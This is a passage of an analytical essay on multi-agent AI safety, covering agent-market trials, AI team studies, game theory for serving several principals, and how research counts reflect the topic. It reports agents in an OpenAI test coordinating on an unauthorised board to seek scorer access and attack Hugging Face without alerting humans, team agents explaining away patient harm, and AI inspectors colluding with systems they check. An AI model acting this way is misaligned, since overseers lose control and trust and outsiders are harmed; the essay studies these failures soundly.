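The agents in the lake game have no owners whose wishes they could act against. Markets in which agents buy and sell for people are closer to the world Critch and Krueger described.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market of this kind. Consumers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay, while other agents answer on behalf of the businesses. Researchers can measure how much people gain from the market and how easily its agents are manipulated. By the test, a shopping agent that lets a seller trick it has failed its own principal, which is a single/single problem even in a crowded market. If people gained little in total even though no agent was tricked, that would be evidence for Critch's view.

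Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each then got an agent and $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both parties, participants rated the deals at around 4, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

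This is the best result for the other side. Many agents served many principals, and the outcome was good for almost everyone. (One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.)

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market that led to no real exchanges. In two of the four markets, each person was equally likely to get Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Everyone in the other two had Opus. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Opus users also made about two more deals each.

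The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

A price $2 too high transfers money from one person to another, so it doesn't make the group as a whole worse off. The finding matters more for oversight, because Christiano wants AI to represent people in complicated institutions, and the people with Haiku couldn't tell how well it was representing them. A better agent would have fixed their problem, which is a reason to work on single systems.

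The trial left out the things Critch worries about. The participants were colleagues, Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive, and nobody outside the office had anything to lose. Reassuringly, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its results once the analysis accounted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers asked for.

### Teams with a single owner

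Having many agents can also cause problems even without a conflict of interest. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single Claude agents and to teams of nine. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They repeated each condition about 30 times.

In one job, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. Catching 27, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would have cost at least $1,445 per patient.

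In the other job, the agents built a program that recommends news articles, and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting readers. The table shows how far the teams' safety scores were below those of a single agent, in percentage points:

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 lower | 3 lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
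| Opus 4.6 | 35 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 lower | 12 to 17 lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. So a company can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on one job will do well on another.

To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records of every sepsis run. In teams, the agents were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in human bystanders since the 1960s. Averaged over the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team. Among runs in which agents did equally well at testing, noticing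 the harm, and trying to fix it, the difference was only 4 points. Diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap in the news job.

Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change anything. In most cases, this made the teams nearly as safe as single agents.

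The study meets about half of the test. Most of the programmers faithfully did their parts, and the whole was still worse. But an agent that sees patients going untreated and explains it away is not serving the hospital well. The safety scores also measure only one side of the trade-off, because a team that missed more cases came closer to the budget, which the owner had also asked for.

Even so, the study shows that alignment training on one agent doesn't guarantee the same behaviour from a group of nine. It also shows that appointing a safety lead can be an easy fix when everyone has the same goal. Two rival companies would find it harder to appoint one for both of them.

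An earlier study, *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), by Shen and colleagues, found similar gaps across 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with safety guidelines. Several people worked on both studies, and the later one reuses the earlier study's tasks, so the two findings are not independent.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) claims more broadly that alignment matters less than the order and pattern in which agents interact. Its main evidence is that changing the order in which agents speak can greatly change the result, even when they all have the same ethical instructions. That is a good reason to test whole groups. But an agent instructed to be fair isn't necessarily aligned, so the claim in the title goes further than this evidence.

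Agents can also get in each other's way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents may come to interact with one another more than people do. *When AI Agents Clash*, a news report on the same research, describes sabotage and escalation among agents in shared digital spaces. In one experiment, three Claude agents with incompatible instructions worked on the same software project. A faithful agent should have reported the conflict instead of fighting over the code if one owner had issued all three sets of instructions. But if the instructions came from three owners, the agents may have been faithfully carrying on a dispute between people.

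In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* uses the case to illustrate that safe parts need not make a safe whole. But the hackers intended harm, so the case doesn't show that harm can arise when nobody intends it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

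In the largest real incident so far, the agents also had a single owner. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face.

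Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They started looking for ways to cheat, and they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work. METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour of recruitment, and each agent could have several. By their classification, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts, 25 were doing work that another agent had assigned them, and 21 wanted to help their peers.

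The incident fails the test. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them. In about 1,300 records, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. OpenAI did not want any of this, so the agents had already failed their principal, and Christiano's side can fairly count the incident as misalignment.

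The incident does show how having many agents can make misalignment worse. The agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and passed on their notes when their time ran out. Some gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others. METR believes that the group reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached even with much more time. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and more than 90% of them joined in. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but added "task impossible, peers doing it".

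As Kosoy had feared, good cooperation made things worse, because the agents cooperated with each other against the wishes of the company they worked for. In one small exception, an agent considering contacting an outside researcher under false pretences asked the others first, and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it.

METR's figures are approximate. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, although METR says that any removal important to the conclusions was disclosed. The investigation didn't establish how many of these agents would have attacked Hugging Face if each had been working alone, so it can't separate the effect of having many agents from the fault in each one.

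### An experiment that would separate the two sides

None of these experiments includes the situation the two sides disagree about most. In that situation, every owner would prefer that nobody take some harmful action, but each gains by taking it, and each has a faithful agent that understands this.

A simple game could create that situation. Each company can choose a fast method that earns its owner 3 units but takes 1 unit from every owner, including its own. Whatever the other companies do, choosing the fast method leaves a company's owner 2 units better off. If all *n* companies choose it, each owner ends up with 3 − *n* units, which is a gain of 1 with two companies, a loss of 2 with five, and a loss of 7 with ten. The experimenter can therefore change the result from harmless to ruinous by adding companies, without altering any agent.

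The owners should be real people who are paid according to the result, as in Project Deal. Each agent should first pass tests individually, including tests of what it does when nobody seems to be watching. After the run, the owners should read the full record and say whether they object to anything their own agent did. A run supports Critch's view only if the group does badly and no owner objects.

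The experimenter would then vary one thing at a time:

| Change | Critch's view predicts | Christiano's view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| More companies, same agents | Much more harm | Little more harm, because agents warn their owners and propose a deal |
| More faithful agents, same companies | Little less harm | Much less harm |
| Enforceable agreements, same agents and companies | Much less harm | Some reduction, but faithful agents already look for other ways to agree |
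| Consulting the owner costs a round of profit | Owners stop asking, and harm rises | Faithful agents act on what the owner would have wanted |

The last row is a small version of the exchange about the automated executive and its board. It is probably the most informative row, because the two sides disagree there about what a faithful agent would do.

The experiment would need many runs. With 30 runs per condition, as in the team study, an estimated group failure rate of 50% could be off by about 18 percentage points in either direction. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two conditions would take about 400 runs of each. The researchers could cut the cost by using simulated owners for most runs and real people for a sample.

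If the agents reached a deal almost every time, that would count against Critch's argument for groups of this size, though perhaps not for a whole economy, because the companies in the production web drift away from their owners over years and the game lasts only an afternoon. If faithful agents repeatedly ruined their owners in such a simple game, it would be hard to explain why they would do better in a world with thousands of companies and much less time to talk.

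## What theory says about serving several people at once

When Critch argued that aligned systems would not be enough, Christiano asked which of the remaining risks technical research could reduce. A partial answer comes from mathematics, some of it Critch's own, about how one machine can serve several people and how several machines can deal with one another. Only some of the results are encouraging, and most can be explained with examples involving a cake and a few delivery vans.

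### Adding up what people want

Alice and Bob jointly own a robot that has to divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. The economist John Harsanyi proposed giving each person's utility (a number for how much they value an outcome) a fixed weight and choosing the action with the highest weighted total. If Alice's weight is *w* and Bob's is 1 − *w*, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*w*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *w*), and sharing it scores 20. The robot therefore shares the cake if *w* is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives it all to the person with more weight.

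Harsanyi's theorem supports this method when the principals hold the same beliefs. In that case, the Pareto-optimal plans are the ones that maximise some fixed weighted sum of the principals' utilities. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one principal without being worse for another.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed that this no longer holds when beliefs differ. In their example, nobody has seen the cake yet. Alice is 90% sure it's red and Bob is 90% sure it's green, though neither cares what colour it is. One plan gives Alice the whole cake if it's red and Bob the whole cake if it's green. Given their own beliefs, Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan, while sharing would give them only 20 each. No fixed weight leads to this plan, because a weight that favours Alice when the cake is red also favours her when it's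 green.

### Weights that move

The plan they both prefer is a bet on the colour of the cake. Critch and Russell's main theorem describes how such bets work in general. A plan is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, the machine always chooses the action that maximises

*w*₁ × P₁ × E₁ + *w*₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here *w*₁ is Alice's starting weight, P₁ is the probability, under her beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far (given what it did), and E₁ is the utility she would expect from the action. The second half is the same for Bob. So the machine uses Alice's own beliefs to judge what is good for her, and it gives her more priority the better those beliefs have predicted events.

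Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, so the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's goes from 1:1 to 9:1. If the robot then sees something else to which Alice gave 0.9 and Bob 0.1, the ratio becomes 81:1. After ten such observations, it is about 3.5 billion to 1. An observation to which Alice gave 0.1 and Bob 0.9 would move the ratio back toward Bob, for example from 81:1 to 9:1.

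A small disagreement may not change how the robot divides the cake. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their colour, a red cake would raise Alice's share of the weight to 60%. That is below two thirds, so the robot would still split the cake. Both would want this, because a bet at those odds is worth only 18 to each.

The proof is short. It uses an imaginary decision-maker who thinks a weighted coin has been secretly tossed. If it landed heads, Alice's beliefs describe the world and her utility is the one to serve, and if it landed tails, the same goes for Bob. Every Pareto-optimal plan is the best plan for this decision-maker, given some weighting of the coin. As she observes the world, she learns how the coin probably landed, and the weights shift according to Bayes' rule. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, she can learn nothing about the coin from what she observes, so the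 weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's recipe.

In a longer paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) cautioned that the coin is a fiction that confuses what is true with what is right. Bob gets less cake because he accepted a bet that looked good to him at the time, not because guessing the colour wrong made him less deserving.

The theorem does not determine the starting weights. As Critch points out, a plan that serves Alice and ignores Bob is also Pareto-optimal. People who aren't principals have no weight, so a delivery system shared by North and South could follow this rule perfectly and still keep residents of the street awake.

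### Whether Bob would keep the deal

Critch argued that principals with different beliefs must accept shifting priorities when they choose a plan, or they will pass up gains that all of them want. This argument is convincing before anyone has seen the cake, but less so once the cake turns out to be red. Bob then gets nothing, although he would have had half under the plan he gave up, and he may still want a share even if he admits that he was wrong about the colour.

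Critch and Russell mention that their result depends on the principals' willingness to honour the contract after the machine has settled its bets. This dependence grows as the stakes rise. After two surprises of the kind described, Bob has 1/82 of the total weight, or just over 1%. A country in his position would still have an army but almost no say over a shared system that might run part of its defences.

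One remedy is to make the bets smaller. Suppose whoever loses the bet could wreck the deal afterwards and end up with something worth 10. The original bet would fail, because the loser would rather have 10 than nothing. But suppose the robot can cut the cake into quarters, and Alice and Bob each value one quarter at 10 and three quarters at 25. If the loser gets one quarter and the winner gets three, the loser has no reason to wreck the deal. Before they see the cake, each expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, which is less than the 27 they could expect if they trusted each other completely, but more than the 20 from sharing.

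Critch and Russell did not analyze the case where principals keep some control over the machine, which they left for later work. Critch and Krueger recommend research on giving every principal this kind of control, for example by requiring passwords from several people before a system will run. A stop button would let Bob protect himself when the robot malfunctions, but it would also let him get out of a bet he has lost.

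### Talking until everyone agrees

Alice and Bob wouldn't need to bet if they could settle their disagreement first. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who had the same beliefs before seeing any evidence can't disagree if each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Scott Aaronson later showed that such people can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however complicated the subject is. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages.

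People rarely start from the same beliefs, and there is no reason to expect them to share a starting point with a machine. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, dropped this assumption and calculated how many messages would be enough for *N* participants to agree about *M* objectives. If the most complicated task has *D* possible states, the number is on the order of

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²)

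For two participants and one objective, this simplifies to *D* + 1/(ε²δ²). If ε and δ are again 0.1, the second part is 10,000, but *D* can be much larger. A situation described by 50 yes-or-no facts has 2⁵⁰ possible states, or about 1.1 quadrillion. At a million messages a second, and ignoring constant factors, Alice and the robot would need 36 years. Doubling the number of participants makes the second part 128 times as large.

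These numbers are upper limits, so a cleverer procedure might do better in many cases. Nayebi also proves a lower limit, and concludes from it that nothing can speed up agreement in general once the number of tasks or participants is exponentially large. The delays also grow exponentially if the participants have limited computing power and their messages are noisy.

Real institutions face an easier problem than this. Two countries that sign an arms treaty don't need the same estimate for every possible state of the world. It may be enough to agree on how many missiles are in each silo. Nayebi also discusses ways to avoid very large task spaces. But the calculation is too optimistic in another respect, because its participants all honestly try to estimate the same quantities and none gains from misleading the others.

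Critch and Russell's rule compares well with these numbers because Alice and Bob don't have to agree about the cake, only to know each other's beliefs.

### Reasons to exaggerate

They also have to tell the truth about what they want. Suppose nine residents vote on what their building's purchasing system should buy. Four want a vegan order, three want cheap meat, and two want a mixture but would choose meat over a vegan order. If everyone votes honestly, the vegan order wins with four votes. If the two who want a mixture vote for meat, meat wins with five votes, and these two are better off for having lied.

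A different voting rule might prevent this particular lie, but according to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, someone will still sometimes gain by misreporting what they want if people may have any preferences, at least three outcomes are possible, and no single person always decides. Gibbard later extended the result to rules that involve chance.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies this to machines that learn what people want by watching them. A machine that assists one person shares that person's goal, so the person has good reason to teach it well. With several people, the machine tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, while each person cares mainly about their own.

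Lying to such a machine can be easy, because some common learning methods amount to matching the average of what people demonstrate. Suppose the purchasing system records what three residents buy for themselves over a month, then copies their average. They want meat to make up 40%, 20% and 10% of the building's order, respectively. If they all shop honestly, the average is about 23%. The first resident can raise it to 40% by buying 90% meat, since (90 + 20 + 10) / 3 = 40. The other two will then respond by buying no meat, and the first by buying only meat. The average ends up at 33%, although two of the three wanted 20% or less.

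Fickinger and colleagues proved that a computer can quickly find the most effective lie even in much more complicated tasks, so a task's complexity doesn't protect against cheating. They compare the problem to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by sending it extreme messages.

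The pranksters could exaggerate without losing anything, whereas the residents have to eat what they buy. Fickinger and colleagues use this difference to get around Gibbard's theorem. In their model, people care about both the results of their own actions and what the machine does later, and β is the weight they give the first relative to the second. In the simplest version, each person makes one choice, then the machine makes one, and all payoffs are whole numbers up to *M*. A person who lies loses at least one unit of their own payoff, which counts as β, and can gain at most *M* from the machine, so honesty is always best if β is greater than *M*.

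Smaller values of β also help. In a vote with three people and three options where only the outcome matters, a third of all possible preferences can give a voter a reason to lie. That share falls to a ninth if the voter's own choice has consequences that matter just as much as the outcome.

This remedy depends on people getting much of what they want through their own actions. Residents who do their own shopping meet that condition, but hardly anyone in the production web does, because machines do nearly all the work there. So the remedy works best before the world becomes the kind Critch worries about.

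Economists often use payments instead. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), describes schemes in which each person pays for the harm their strategic behaviour does to others. Payments work less well when some people are much richer than others, because the amount someone will pay is then a poor guide to how much they care.

### What pooled ratings do to disagreement

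Companies already use something like an election to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose between two answers, and a model that scores answers learns from those choices, usually without information about who the raters were or why they chose each answer.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They proved that, given enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. Computational social choice, the field that Critch scored 7 out of 10, studies voting rules like this one.

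In their example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants and asks them whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of the users have high incomes and would each gain 1 unit if the assistant used the space for something else. The other 20% would each gain 20 units from the information. Showing it is worth an average of 4 units per user, while leaving it out is worth only 0.8. But 80% of the users prefer to leave it out, so the company trains the assistant to do that.

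The Borda count behaves less predictably with three answers. Suppose three raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to C and C to A. The table shows what share of comparisons each answer wins on average:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Raters never see C | 60% | 40% | – |
| Three raters pretend to like B least | 60% | 40% | 50% |

When everyone is honest, B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A. If C is left out, A wins. The company decides which answers the raters compare, so it can change the result, perhaps unknowingly, without changing anyone's vote. The three raters who like A best can also make A win by pretending to dislike B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to lie in this way.

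They suggest learning a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless. The method found the conflict by itself. When they gave lower scores to answers with a wide range, the model was much less likely to favor answering prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. This helps a company find out that people disagree, but the company still has to decide whose view should prevail.

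The result also complicates the argument for aligning single systems first. A chatbot trained on thousands of people's ratings already has many principals in one sense, even if the company that owns it has only one goal. Researchers who use this kind of training to study single/single alignment rely on a voting rule that few of them chose deliberately.

### Programs that read each other's code

Unlike people, machines may be able to inspect each other's decision-making before they act. Suppose North and South face their original choice about night vans, but for a single night, so neither can gain later by holding back now. As before, they earn 3 each if both keep their vans in and 2 each if both send them out. If only one company sends its vans out, it earns 4 and its rival earns 1.

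In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered what happens if each company submits a program that can read the other's. One such program keeps the vans in if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise sends them out. If both companies submit this program, they earn 3 each. A company that switches to any other program can earn at most 2, because its rival's vans will be out. Neither gains by switching, so they cooperate without a contract, even if there is only one night.

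Tennenholtz also proved that programs like this can support any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. For North and South, that minimum is 2. The programs can therefore support the outcome where both earn 3, but also one where South always keeps its vans in and North tosses a coin each night to decide whether to do the same. North then earns 3.5 on average and South earns 2. The companies still have to bargain over which outcome their programs will enforce.

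A program that cooperates only with an identical copy of itself is also fragile. If South's programmer adds a harmless comment to the code, both companies send their vans out. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a sturdier program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it.

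Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. This is hard to guess, because each search seems to depend on the other succeeding first, so we might expect both to fail. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains why this happens. If a proof system can prove that "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it has a short enough proof, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can establish this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Both searches then succeed. Löb's original theorem doesn't limit the length of a proof, but a real computer has to stop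 searching at some point, so Critch proved a version with a limit.

FairBot can cooperate with programs that look nothing like it, as long as they cooperate whenever they can prove that FairBot will. Selfish programs can't exploit it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs that run each other's code instead of proving things about it. Such a program treats two opponents the same way if they behave the same way.

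### Cooperation that leaves people out

Suppose South still employs a human dispatcher, who intends to keep the vans in. North's FairBot searches for a proof that South's vans will stay in, but finds none because people don't have source code, so it sends North's vans out. South then earns 1 if the dispatcher keeps the vans in anyway and 2 if the dispatcher sends them out. South would earn 3 if it replaced the dispatcher with a FairBot, so it gains from the replacement even if the dispatcher is excellent at the job.

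In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger extended their concern about machines coordinating without people to research on transparent programs. They worried that a highly cooperative machine economy would shut people out because it is so hard to prove mathematically that a person can be trusted. They suggested using models of human decision-making from cognitive science so that a machine could judge how cooperative a person is likely to be.

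There may be simpler ways to keep people involved. South could keep its dispatcher and adopt a binding rule against night vans that North can check. If the companies deal with each other every day, the prospect of future profits can also keep them cooperating without proofs. People are therefore at the greatest disadvantage in fast, one-off deals between strangers.

Cooperation among machines can also work against the people they are supposed to serve. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with safety methods in which one AI system checks another. If both systems would benefit from hiding a problem, but each is tempted to report the other, they face the same choice as North and South, except that here people want the cooperation to fail.

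Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They also extended it to programs with only partial information about each other, such as an AI system that knows only that another system comes from the same company. In their experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation to persist, and made cooperation more common when successful programs replaced unsuccessful ones. They conclude that designers should control how much AI systems can learn about one another. This complicates Kosoy's proposal to let aligned systems design cooperation, because the openness that would help North's and South's agents make peace could also help an AI inspector collude with the system it inspects.

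### What real institutions lack

The theorem on shifting weights applies to a fixed group of principals whose wishes don't change, but companies replace their directors and governments lose elections. A new government might find that its predecessor's bad forecasts had left the country with 1% of the say in a shared system, and voters might not feel bound by that.

The theory also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own after hearing them. But if Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, his disagreement should make her less confident. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for what he knows. Rival countries often keep such information secret because it is valuable. They may also exaggerate how well they would do alone to get a better starting weight.

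The results on transparent programs assume that each side can prove things about the other's code. Today's leading AI systems are networks with enormous numbers of parameters, and having a complete copy of one doesn't give anyone a way to prove that it will keep a promise. Even if North could prove this about the program South showed it, it would still have to check that South was running the same program that night.

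These results all assume, too, that each machine carries out the plan its principals chose. Critch and Russell acknowledge that aligning a machine with even one person is very difficult, and say that nobody should ignore this problem. Christiano's side could fairly reply that a perfect plan for sharing a machine is of little use if the machine won't follow it. But two countries might need to see an acceptable plan before they agree to stop racing, and they would need it before either finished building the machine.

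Critch and Russell's proof requires only basic facts about convexity and linear algebra. They took this as a sign that there might be more easy results to find.

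## How far alignment research took the argument up

Critch and Russell hoped there were more easy results to find about machines that serve several people. Some researchers looked for them, but it is hard to tell how many did so because of Critch and Krueger, since researchers can arrive at the same idea independently. People can also cite an argument, borrow its vocabulary, do the research it recommends or change their priorities, and any one of these can happen without the others.

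### What early readers made of it

Shah highlighted ARCHES in a weekly newsletter on alignment in 2020, but left out its 29 research directions to keep the summary short. In a later issue that year, Shah considered what someone with technical skills should work on. Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from failures of intent alignment at 10% if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing extra, and gave the dangers of a many-party world roughly the same weight. Shah thought intent alignment was getting 10 to 100 times as much effort as many-party problems within the effective altruism movement, but that it was also a single technical problem with less uncertainty about it, whereas societies had mostly handled many-party problems through regulation, without much technical research.

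Shah ended up unsure which of the two problems to recommend. If they are equally important, this suggests Shah thought the more crowded one was easier to make progress on. Suppose it has 10 to 100 times as many researchers, and the value of adding another falls in proportion to the number already there. It would then have to be 10 to 100 times easier for the two to be equally worth recommending. Shah gave no such figure, and it would be smaller if crowding matters less than this.

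Krueger and Critch, who wrote ARCHES together, disagreed on how far researchers could leave alignment to companies. In an exchange with Shah, Krueger disputed Critch's premise behind the 2020 scores and didn't expect commercial incentives to solve single/single delegation well enough or soon enough. Shah replied that this was where the 10% came from, and perhaps a large part of why Shah and Critch had different priorities. Shah also conceded that nearly all of the arguments for expecting institutions to cope would fail if AI made a sudden, enormous jump.

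A survey from August 2020, two months after ARCHES, shows what other researchers feared. It went to 135 people at safety and governance organisations, including Critch's and Krueger's, and 75 answered. They had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the cause:

- One hostile superintelligent system takes over.
- Several systems learn to seek influence, then turn on people.
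- AI pursues goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about.
- AI makes a war between humans catastrophic.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median answer for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one of them. About 69% of respondents had become less worried about the single superintelligence since they entered the field.

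None of the five scenarios was an economy that stops needing people, so a researcher who shared Critch's worry would have had to put it under "other". The survey shows that by 2020 many researchers had moved away from the picture of one all-powerful machine, but not how many of them leaned towards Critch's. When the organisers published the results in 2021, the production web had just come out. They mentioned that it and Christiano's story seemed to have been well received, and took this as a sign that such scenarios deserved more work.

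### A story filed under alignment

*Threat Model Literature Review*, published by DeepMind researchers in November 2022, sorts ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. It classifies each by its technical cause and the path from that cause to disaster. In eight, the path involves a misaligned system that seeks power. The other two, Critch's production web and the first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, share a category in which the harm comes from several systems interacting.

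The review treats interaction separately, but it attributes both stories to specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. Because that is a fault in individual systems, the review adopts Christiano's reading of the production web and leaves less room for Critch's.

The review's short assessment finds the story plausible because society already has similar problems without advanced AI, such as fossil fuel companies. The only weakness it lists comes from commenters, who said such failures would no longer threaten humanity's existence if someone solved "single-single alignment". The review judged every account by how useful it was for choosing alignment projects, so it didn't assess the whole argument. But it shows how the argument could be summarized fairly at a leading company and still give alignment researchers no reason to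 change their work.

### Citations and vocabulary

The DeepMind review used Critch and Krueger's vocabulary to state the main objection to their view. In October 2020, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* approvingly adopted their distinction between safety and existential safety. It argued that humanity could go extinct from the combined side effects of many AI systems even if engineers made self-driving cars perfectly safe. The academic history by Burden et al. defines "AI existential safety" in nearly the same words as Critch did in 2020, which is much better evidence of influence than a shared worry would be.

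Critch had also wanted people to speak plainly about extinction. The preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* says that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. Five years later, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* printed company leaders' own estimates of the chance of AI doom beside the names of their safety teams. Progress in AI probably did far more to bring about this openness than any one paper.

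Citations can also overstate how far the argument was taken up. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists ARCHES among the seven main sources for its categories of safety research. It cites ARCHES again on AI systems that come with a mathematical proof of safety, which is a way to make a single system trustworthy. For the dangers of many systems interacting, it relies on newer work, much of it by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

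Some of the influence is indirect. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Krueger co-wrote, names ARCHES as a forerunner. Arb Research's list includes *Agentic Interpretability: A Strategy Against Gradual Disempowerment*. The title refers to a worry about whole societies, but Arb Research files the paper under ordinary interpretability, so a count of papers on multi-agent safety would miss it.

### Counting papers

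Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made the best-known count of what companies publish. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the category that fit it best.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
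| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Five smaller categories | 11 | 14% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | 0% |

The large share for human feedback fits Critch's claim in 2020 that companies would handle preference learning themselves. Delaney and colleagues similarly explain it by pointing out that training on feedback makes a chatbot less offensive and more useful.

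The finding that none of the 80 papers were on multi-agent safety is less reliable than it looks. In a random sample, it would suggest a true share below about 4%, but this search was more likely to miss multi-agent safety than other subjects. It required that the first author work at one of the companies or that the company's own website link to the paper, and it searched for particular words in titles. It missed Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for how well agents cooperate, and other DeepMind work on norms and cooperation. When Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the count on LessWrong, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind replied that the data also missed about half of the output of DeepMind's interpretability team.

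A much larger count from 2026 covers every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers and classified 2,328 as AI safety. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 45 (just under 2%) were about multi-agent safety, compared with 657 on interpretability and 457 on alignment training.

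Both counts measure the "many systems" half of the argument better than the "many people" half. The conference count classifies fairness separately from safety, and Delaney and colleagues leave out technical work on governance. Critch scored fairness, accountability and social choice between 6 and 8, but a large increase in work on all three might barely show up in either count.

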